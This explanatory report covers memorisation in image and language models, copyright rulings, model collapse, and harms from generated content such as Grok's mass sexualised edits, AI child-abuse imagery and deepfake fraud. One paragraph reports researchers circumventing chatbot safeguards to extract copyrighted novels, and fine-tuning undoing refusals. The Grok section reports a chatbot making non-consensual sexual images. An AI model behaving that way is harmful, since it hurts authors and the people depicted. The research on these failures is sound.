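In 2023 Nasr and colleagues showed that large image generators also memorise, using Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model trained on 160 million captioned pictures. They chose the 350,000 most duplicated pictures, which they expected the model to be most likely to copy, and generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in all. They then looked for captions that kept producing nearly the same image and compared those images with the training set. They found 94 copies using a fixed distance threshold and raised the total to 109 by inspecting images by eye, or about one copy for every 3,200 captions.

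Most of the recovered pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. This is partly because of how the candidates were chosen, but a separate search for the 10,000 most unusual training pictures recovered none.

Imagen, a larger Google model, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data and three of the 500 most unusual, each of which appeared only once. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity and longer training on a smaller data set.

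Stable Diffusion could not have stored most of its training set. It has 890 million parameters, fewer than six for each training picture, while an uncompressed picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values.

*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier extraction studies relied on outside help such as known captions or access to the training set. Their counts are therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would meet a copy. They may also understate memorisation, since a search can miss copies. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) recovered training pictures from several later systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. Some were largely intact, but a search could match them only after masking part of the image. Such copies appeared even in systems whose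 developers had removed duplicates.

### When copying begins

A diffusion model that reached the exact optimum of its training would only copy. The network learns to estimate the original from a noisy picture x. If the only possible originals are the training pictures, the best estimate is an average of them, in which training picture xᵢ has a weight proportional to

exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is the strength of the noise. (This leaves out a rescaling that some versions apply.) As σ approaches zero, the nearest training picture gets practically all the weight, so generation ends at a training picture. A diffusion model can create something new only because its training stops short of this optimum.

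In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) studied how long a diffusion model can train before it starts copying its training pictures. They trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale faces. Picture quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per training picture, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 pictures. At that rate, a model trained on fewer than about 330 pictures would start copying before quality levelled off.

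The network learns the broad shape of the distribution first and the sharp detail around individual pictures much later. Copying starts later with a larger training set. This delay remained when every training step used the whole set, so it does not arise only because the network sees each picture less often. Larger networks reached both stages sooner. If the set is large enough for the size of the network, copying never begins, because the network lacks the capacity.

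Developers can therefore reduce copying by adding data or stopping training earlier. But the experiments used tiny pictures without captions, so they do not show how soon a text-guided model would copy a picture that appears a hundred times in its data.

### Books in language models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a probability of at least 0.1 per cent as memorisation. This threshold is demanding because it requires the model to give each correct token a probability of about 87 per cent on average. In a novel published after the models' training, no passage came close to the threshold, apart from standard text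 such as the copyright notice and popular quotations.

The table shows how much of two books each of three models could reproduce in such passages, at higher thresholds. *Harry Potter* refers to the first novel in the series, and *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | Probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
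| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The developers of all three models had used Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 per cent of sampled passages from the collection overall, but nearly all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*. For most of the 200 books, less than 2 per cent of the text was extractable.

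Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing books, but Ahmed and colleagues found that these could fail. In August and September 2025 they recovered 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. They had to circumvent the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini and Grok. The settings differed between systems, so these figures are not a ranking. *Harry Potter* was an extreme case, and most attempts on the 11 copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less.

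A model that refuses to reproduce a text may still have memorised it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 81 copyrighted books. The standard model reproduced no run of more than 26 words, but after fine-tuning, GPT-4o and two other commercial models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books. Llama 3.1 405B, whose developer published versions from before and after post-training, had already memorised such text before post-training. By the same measure, it reproduced up to 92 per cent of a book at that stage, 10 to 25 per cent after post-training, and 50 to 80 per cent once the researchers had fine-tuned it.

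Those percentages overstate the copying because they include every matching run of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt. When Liu and colleagues tested models on authors outside the fine-tuning data, about three quarters of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words. The longest runs are much stronger evidence of copying. Some exceeded 460 words, and runs of at least 50 words covered 69 per cent of the children's novel *Coraline*.

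All these studies looked for copies, often where copies were most likely. Someone who asks for a new story or picture will usually get one, and the low averages for Books3 and Stable Diffusion support this. But even when the average is low, memorisation can still harm the author of a memorised book or the person in a memorised photograph.

### Private data

Fifty-eight per cent of the pictures recovered from Stable Diffusion had a recognisable person as their main subject. These photographs were already public, but LAION, the source of the model's training data, also contained patients' medical images that had reached the internet by accident. A model trained on hospital records could leak material that was never public.

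A model can also reveal that a record was in its training set without reproducing it. If every patient in the set has the same disease, for example, this reveals a patient's diagnosis. On CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues correctly identified 71 per cent of training pictures while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. Their success rate rose from 7 per cent to nearly 100 per cent as the models' FID improved.

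### What the courts have decided

Courts disagree about whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a work. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German organisation that manages music rights, in a case about song lyrics in OpenAI's models. The court found that lyrics memorised in the model and lyrics in its output can both be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote about it in January 2026.

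Also in November 2025, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy. In a passage Liu and colleagues quote, the court found that the model "does not itself store the data on which it was trained." That is true of almost all the training images, but hard to reconcile with the 109 that researchers recovered from one version of the model. Liu and colleagues think the court might have decided differently if it had seen evidence that the weights retained copies. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* that Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal.

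GEMA won again in Munich in July 2026, this time against the American music generator Suno. The court treated memorisation in the model as reproduction and compared it to the lossy compression of a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). It barred Suno from producing close imitations of six songs (The Munich Eye, *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*) and ordered it to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026).

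American cases have mainly concerned fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. In 2025 two courts held that training by Anthropic and Meta could qualify as fair use. Ahmed and colleagues note that the writers who sued had not shown in either case that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research service on Westlaw's material, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). But the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports.

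Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the European Union's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing responses from Gemini. The court may soon address the issue, but such opinions do not bind it.

The measurements support neither side's general account of how models work. Comparing a model to a compressed copy fits what Llama 3.1 70B retains of *Harry Potter*, but not the few fragments it retains of *Sandman Slim*. Cooper and colleagues conclude that such differences weaken the developers' fair use defence, but also make it harder for authors to sue as a single class. If a court found that a model was an infringing copy, it could order the model destroyed.

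### Three ways to reduce copying

The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports that removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation. This takes little computation compared with training, although near-duplicates are harder to find than exact ones. It cannot stop a model from reproducing unusual items like the three that Imagen reproduced, and a famous passage may still appear in thousands of otherwise different documents. Microsoft did not train Phi-4 on whole copyrighted books, but the model still reproduced well-known quotations from one.

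An output filter compares each response with protected works and blocks matches. The developer must keep a searchable copy of those works, and the filter may block legitimate quotations. Gemini has such a filter, but Ahmed and colleagues still recovered most of a novel from it. A filter also leaves the model's weights unchanged, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter. Filtering may therefore help a developer argue fair use in America, but it wouldn't address the Munich court's finding about copies inside the model.

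Differential privacy limits how much any one training item can affect the model. Let D and D′ be training sets that differ in one item. For every possible set of resulting models E, training must satisfy

P(model from D is in E) ≤ e^ε · P(model from D′ is in E) + δ

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 2, adding an item can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 7.4, apart from that allowance. Developers achieve this by capping each item's influence on every training step and adding noise, which makes the model worse. Nasr and colleagues found no acceptable balance between privacy and quality for diffusion models. In 2025 Google trained a small language model, VaultGemma, with ε = 2 and detected no memorisation, but its performance was comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

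The guarantee also weakens with repetition. For an item that appears 100 times, the factor becomes e^(100ε), which offers no protection, so differential privacy works best after duplicates are removed. VaultGemma's guarantee covers individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, so it is much weaker for a whole novel, which fills more than a hundred of them.

### Illegal images in the training set

Some material should never enter a training set, whether or not a model copies it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image links and captions. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the list, and in August 2024 it published a version with 2,236 links removed.

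Anyone who downloaded the pictures on the original list could have acquired illegal images without knowing it. Output filters and differential privacy do not remove those images from the downloaded data, and removing duplicates still leaves one copy of each. Training on such images may also help a model generate new abuse imagery, even if it reproduces none of them.

Before training, developers can check pictures against digital fingerprints of known abuse material, so that people don't have to look at the pictures. But fingerprints miss material that nobody has catalogued yet, and cleaning the list of training pictures did not change the models that developers had already trained on it.

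## What happens when models are trained on generated content?

Model collapse is the degradation of successive models trained on the outputs of earlier ones. Developers collect much of their training data from the web, which now contains a lot of generated text, so a new model may be trained partly on its predecessors' output.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

If we draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, and repeat the process with each new curve, the expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent each generation. This happens because the fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean, which lies closer to them than the true centre does. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the original.

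Rare values disappear first. If the normal curve shrinks to 37 per cent of its variance and keeps its centre, values more than one original standard deviation away fall from 32 to 10 per cent of the output, and those more than three away fall from one in 370 to about one in 1.4 million.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But this average stays constant only because the variance grows a lot in a few runs. In a typical run, it still falls to about 36 per cent of its starting value after 100 generations. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that with a fixed sample size the variance eventually shrinks to zero even with this correction.

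Larger samples slow the loss of variance, and with a million numbers per generation, only a millionth of it would disappear each time. They preserve rare items less well than they preserve variance. A phrase that occurs in one document in a million is missing from 37 per cent of samples of a million documents, and later models then have no examples to learn it from.

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error. Finite samples miss rare items. A model may be too limited to represent its data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks. Training may also fail to find the best fit the model can achieve. These errors compound because each model's mistakes become part of the next model's training data.

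### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues ran the founding experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. The model then wrote the next 64 tokens for each 64-token passage in the training set, producing a dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and continued for nine generations, repeating the experiment five times.

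When models were trained without any real data after the first round, their perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation was also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

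The models generated text with beam search, which probably made the collapse worse. Beam search looks for a highly likely continuation instead of drawing one at random, so each generated set was already short of unusual text. Also, few developers would discard all or most of the real data, as these experiments did.

### Keeping the real data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of training each new generation of models: replacing the earlier data with newly generated data, or accumulating data by adding each generated set to the real data and earlier sets. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Replacing the data raised the loss on test stories with each generation, while accumulating data kept it level or lowered it. A diffusion model of molecules showed the same contrast over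 eight generations.

Linear regression shows why. With replacement, every generation adds a fresh error to those it inherits, so after n generations the error is n times that of the first model. With accumulation, the i-th generation supplies only 1/i of the training set. Its random errors shift the fit by 1/i as much, which adds 1/i² to the squared error:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

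The error therefore never exceeds 1.64 times that of the first model. The size of the training set explains only part of the benefit, because the error still rises without limit, though slowly, when purely generated sets grow at the same rate.

| Training data in generation n | Squared error after 100 generations (first model = 1) |
|---|---|
| Latest generated set only | 100 |
| Generated data only, in a set that grows each time | about 5.2 |
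| Real data plus all generated sets | 1.63 |
| The same total amount of real data | about 0.01 |

The last row follows from the same formula when there are many more examples than parameters. It shows that accumulation keeps error from growing without limit but loses most of the benefit of a larger training set. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise reports that accumulating generated data gives a worse final model than training only on real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, the model in this example collapses even with accumulation.

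The language-model experiments also did not include human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories used as real data. In a third test, on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the decline of VAEs but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that even a 1 per cent share of generated data can do harm. They also analysed linear regression, but assumed that the generated data follow a slightly wrong rule. As the training set grows, the usual errors shrink towards zero, but an extra error remains, proportional to

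(generated share)² × (mismatch between the real and generated rules)

Adding more of the same mixture cannot remove this error, so larger training sets eventually stop helping. But when generated data makes up 1 per cent of the mixture, the remaining error is a ten-thousandth of what purely generated data would leave. A developer would notice it only after reducing every other error to that level. Dohmatob and colleagues also found that larger models are generally affected more, up to a size threshold that can be extremely high for large data sets.

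The results of Dohmatob and colleagues are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the first group asked whether more data keep reducing the error, and the second asked whether the error grows without limit. Neither study establishes how much real data a developer needs. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small, fixed proportions of real data appear insufficient to prevent collapse and that enough human data can prevent it, but that what happens between these two cases is still hard to characterise.

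### How much of the web is generated?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. It counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. In August 2026, about 24 per cent of these contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 33 per cent for English-only pages and 17 per cent for pages without English. It was 27.5 per cent on the least-linked sites but 11.6 per cent on the most central ones, so developers can avoid much generated text by choosing more central sites.

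In the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure, although they used the same main detector: 10 per cent of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026 showed signs of AI. Visokay and colleagues corrected for generated pages that the detector missed, but this explains little of the gap. If the detector missed a quarter of generated pages, correcting for that alone would raise Pew's figure only to about 13 per cent. The studies also set the detector's threshold differently and selected different pages and text.

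Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on pages from before 2022, when generated text was rare. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of English pages and 28.5 per cent of bilingual ones. In other languages, it recognised only 36 per cent of the generated texts in a test set, but older models had written most of these texts. If it recognises 60 per cent of the generated texts in those languages on the web, the estimate for pages without English falls from 17 to about 10 per cent. They used the second detector only on pages containing English, and according to their own model it performed close to chance on web pages. The stated range for the whole web, 22.9 to 24.4 per cent, is therefore probably too narrow.

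The share is higher among new pages, because the web still contains many old ones. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages from the Internet Archive and classified about 35 per cent of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Pew Research Center also found 35 per cent among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but notes that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date. The company Graphite found an even higher share among new English articles. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that, in Graphite's data, generated articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024 and that the two had stayed roughly equal since. Graphite used one detector for that analysis. Its later analysis, described in *Five Percent*, used three detectors and 55,400 articles.

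There is much less evidence on images. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined top search results in Spain, Germany and Poland and found AI-generated imagery in about 25 per cent of those on TikTok and 5 per cent of those on Instagram. These figures cover only selected searches on two platforms, so they cannot be extended to the web as a whole.

### Why selected data can help

Developers also train on generated data deliberately, often with success. For example, models with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn to write simple, coherent English from the generated children's stories used in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment. Developers choose what to generate and what to keep, whereas the collapse experiments trained new models on all of the earlier models' output.

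*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that most of the benefit of generated text came from rephrasing existing documents. Textbook-style material written from scratch often made models worse, even when mixed with a lot of natural text. This is probably because a rephrased page takes its subject and facts from a real one, while a textbook written from scratch contains only what the generating model already tends to produce.

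Checking generated content before training on it adds information from outside the model. Suppose a model solves a programming task in 30 per cent of attempts, and automatic tests accept 95 per cent of correct programs and 5 per cent of wrong ones. About 89 per cent of the accepted programs are then correct, so a model trained on them learns from much better examples than the first model usually produces. If the first model instead judged its own programs no better than chance, only 30 per cent of the programs it accepted would be correct. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers relies on this principle.

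*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) distinguishes between the near-term improvements that such checking brings and its long-term convergence. The checker's errors matter more over many rounds, because faulty programs that the tests miss pass every time and can become more common. A checker also cannot select a solution that the model never produces. If a model solves easy tasks 90 per cent of the time and hard ones 1 per cent, equal numbers of attempts yield 90 solutions to easy tasks for every solution to a hard one, so the developer has to make far more attempts at the hard tasks to balance the two.

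### Which predictions have come true?

A 2022 Europol report, cited by Axios, estimated that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026. All the estimates above are far lower, although they do not cover private messages or most social media. Generated text has still become a large part of the web, as predicted.

Shumailov and colleagues warned that newer models might become increasingly difficult to train without web data from before the mass adoption of AI or direct access to human data. So far models have kept improving, and in the results OpenAI published in November 2026, its recent models had the lowest losses. This does not show that generated text is harmless, because developers select their data carefully and can still use archives from before 2022. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes recovery from collapse as nearly impossible, but a developer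 who has kept the original data can train a new model on it.

There is some evidence that the web is losing variety. Dolezal and colleagues found that generated or AI-assisted websites were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning than other websites were. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text and factual errors, but a comparison of 33 monthly samples could miss a modest effect. They also leave open whether collapse occurs only when a model learns from its own outputs or can also occur when different models learn from each other's. Because models from competing companies often give similar answers, mixing their outputs may restore less variety than expected.

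### Rare words and rare diseases

A model can lose rare cases while its average score hardly changes. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which translation systems favoured the French masculine *président* over the feminine *présidente*. When the systems were trained repeatedly on their own output, the feminine plural *présidentes* vanished. Vanmassenhove argues that such forms carry grammatical precision and social meaning, so losing them makes the language poorer even if most sentences remain fluent.

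Minority languages are particularly exposed to generated text because they have little human-written text. If a language has 10,000 human-written pages and a company adds 30,000 machine-translated ones, three quarters of the available text is generated, although the effect on the web as a whole is negligible. Removing the generated text is also difficult. More than half of the non-English pages that Visokay and colleagues sampled were in languages that none of their detector tests covered.

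Medical data can lose rare conditions in the same way. Suppose a hospital replaces its patient records with 50,000 generated ones, then trains each new model only on the previous model's records. A condition that affects one patient in 20,000 should appear two or three times. Even if every model reproduced the frequencies in its training data perfectly, the probability that the condition had vanished by chance would be 8 per cent after one generation, 46 per cent after five and 65 per cent after ten. A diagnostic system that never recognised the condition would lose only 0.005 percentage points of overall accuracy, so the hospital would have to test for it separately. Examples of unusual accidents or attacks, which developers use to train safety systems, could also disappear unnoticed.

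## What harm has generated content done, and how much of it depends on deception?

Generated content can degrade later models, but it can also harm people directly. Some of the harm to people depends on someone believing the content is real. A fraudster who clones a manager's voice gets nothing if the employee recognises the clone. But a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl can humiliate her even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. A perfect detector of generated content would therefore stop the fraud but do little to prevent the humiliation.

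These harms can't be measured in a common unit, so nobody can say what share of the total depends on deception. Fraud, which causes the clearest financial losses, depends on it, but the largest documented counts are of sexual images, which can do harm without deceiving anyone.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X could ask Grok's account there to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. Requests surged on 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

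Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues took 525,000 images from the first week of January, used one AI model to find those showing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Their conservative estimate was 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41 per cent of the total. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified about 65 per cent of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which implies more than three million sexualised images. The two estimates are compatible because the Center also included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear.

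The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and used them to estimate a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but that is a legal category, and the Center's definition was broader.

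A chatbot's account had posted these pictures, so viewers had good reason to know that they were generated. The women in them still objected. "I didn't give you my permission," one wrote on 5 January.

Sexual deepfakes were common before Grok, but mostly on specialised sites. One of the largest, Mr. Deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. With Grok on X, users needed no special software, and the victim's followers could see the result.

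On 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of pictures. A week later it said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app or website.

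International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform in June. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), relaying Reuters, described findings that Grok would produce sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

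Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, but most regulators have moved more slowly. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. Three weeks later, according to the Digital Policy Alert database, it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, so the case concerns only X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that in October it narrowed the case to illegal content and was still gathering evidence. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that Britain's data protection regulator is also investigating.

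The European Commission is also investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents that reportedly show Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If so, the company had too few people to test the feature properly, let alone respond to millions of requests.

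### Removal duties and bans

The main American law on such images, the Take It Down Act, was signed in May 2025, before the Grok episode. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The law covers generated images that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones, but prosecutors do not have to show that anyone was deceived. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

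Removing an image limits its spread but cannot undo its publication, and the victim has to find it first. At its average rate in early January, Grok would have posted another 400,000 sexualised images of women during one 48-hour removal period. Civil liberties groups object that the Act has few safeguards against false requests, so people could use it to suppress lawful material.

Since February 2026 it has been a crime in Britain to create or request an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, even if nobody publishes it. Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

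The European Union has gone further by banning the tools. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Parliament's *AI Act* says that a system remains legal if it has adequate technical safeguards against producing such material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services.

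Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that nine of the ten most visited "nudifier" websites, which remove the clothes from people in photographs, were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. These sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. A visit may not produce a picture, so these figures measure demand better than harm. Mantzarlis and a colleague also tested ten sites, using a realistic generated photograph to avoid using one of a real person. No site rejected the photograph for its content, and six produced a nude version for free.

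The sites mostly ask users to tick a box confirming that the person pictured has consented. They have no obvious way to check this, and a regulator cannot easily test the sites because a proper test needs photographs of real people. Mantzarlis suggests a legal exemption that would let testers use pictures donated for testing.

### Images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, searches for child sexual abuse material online and has it removed. Its analysts look at each item, so its figures are confirmed cases rather than estimates. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives the totals for 2025, and Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* gives those for the first half of 2026. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the figures for reports, and IWF's *Hundreds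 of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives those for children's own reports.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated still images | about 7,000 | about 4,500 | 6,310 |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | – |
| Children's own reports of sexual images they believed were faked | – | 397 | 420 |

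The 2024 figure for still images is calculated from the IWF's statement that images and videos together rose by 14 per cent in 2025, to 8,029. Still images therefore fell by about a third that year, while videos rose from almost none to thousands. The widely reported 40 per cent increase compares half of 2026 with all of 2025, when the number of still images was unusually low. Even so, at the current rate 2026 would end with more than 12,000 still images, well above the 2024 total.

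The generated videos are also more extreme than other criminal videos. The IWF placed 65 per cent of the generated videos in the most serious category under British law, which includes rape and torture, against 43 per cent of the others. Girls appeared in 98 per cent of the generated images from 2026 for which analysts recorded age and sex, and the IWF says some images showed children under two.

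Generated material is still a small part of what the IWF finds. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives 312,030 confirmed reports for the year, so about one in 640 contained realistic generated material. The true share could be higher, because analysts may not recognise the most convincing fakes. The counts also depend on where the IWF searches, and much of the material may circulate privately.

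The last row of the table comes from a British helpline where children can report sexual images of themselves. The count relies on the child's belief that a picture is fake, and it includes pictures edited without AI. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 reports in early 2026 involved illegal material. These children know that they never posed for the pictures, but that does not protect them from bullying or extortion. A blackmailer needs the child to fear what others will think, and some children will pay even if they could prove the picture was fake.

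Identifying generated images does help police search for children shown in abuse pictures, because investigators need to know whether the child exists. But a generated picture may also show a real child's face, so correctly labelling it as generated would not end the investigation.

British law treats images of child abuse as illegal however they were made. It also bans adapting a model to produce them, with a sentence of up to five years, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026).

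### Fraud by impersonation

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud until joining a video call that appeared to include the officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, which the police believe the fraudsters made from public recordings. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about US$25 million.

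The fraud depended on the employee believing the video, but only until the transfers went through. Detecting the deepfakes a day later would not have recovered the money. But a call to the officer's usual number could have exposed the fraud without any analysis of the video.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report for 2025. It received more than 22,000 such complaints, with losses of about $893 million, roughly 4 per cent of the nearly $21 billion that victims reported overall. These figures rely on victims' accounts. Many people never report fraud, some who do may not realise that a voice was cloned, and others may blame AI for an ordinary impersonation. The category also includes generated text and fake profiles, so it is a poor measure of voice cloning.

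Fraudsters also use deepfakes in advertisements, where one fake can reach many people. In December 2026 the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had been displayed billions of times in the EU. Some showed AI-generated versions of public figures who appeared to have profited from an investment. The totals cover all scam advertisements, and the Commission did not say how many used AI. Meta can still contest the findings.

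*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) cites reports of customers who allegedly obtained refunds with AI-altered pictures of rotten food or damaged goods. Platforms said they could not determine whether the pictures were genuine. A California court rejected a generated video of a supposed witness and penalised the side that submitted it. These are individual cases, and nobody knows how often such evidence succeeds.

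### False scenes and false sources

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify found that the three most viewed fake videos had together received more than 100 million views. View counts do not show how many people believed a video or whether it changed what they did. One of the few measurable effects came in May 2023, when a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down American share prices, which recovered within minutes of official denials.

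Some people share generated images without caring whether they are real. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, a generated image of a crying girl with a puppy in a boat spread widely in the United States. A Republican official who had shared it learned that it was fake but left it up, saying it represented what the victims were going through. Labelling the image as generated would have corrected the factual error, but the image would still have served its political purpose.

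Organised influence campaigns use generated text as well as pictures. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign, The Record reported. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Some of the campaign's claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under the journalists' names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

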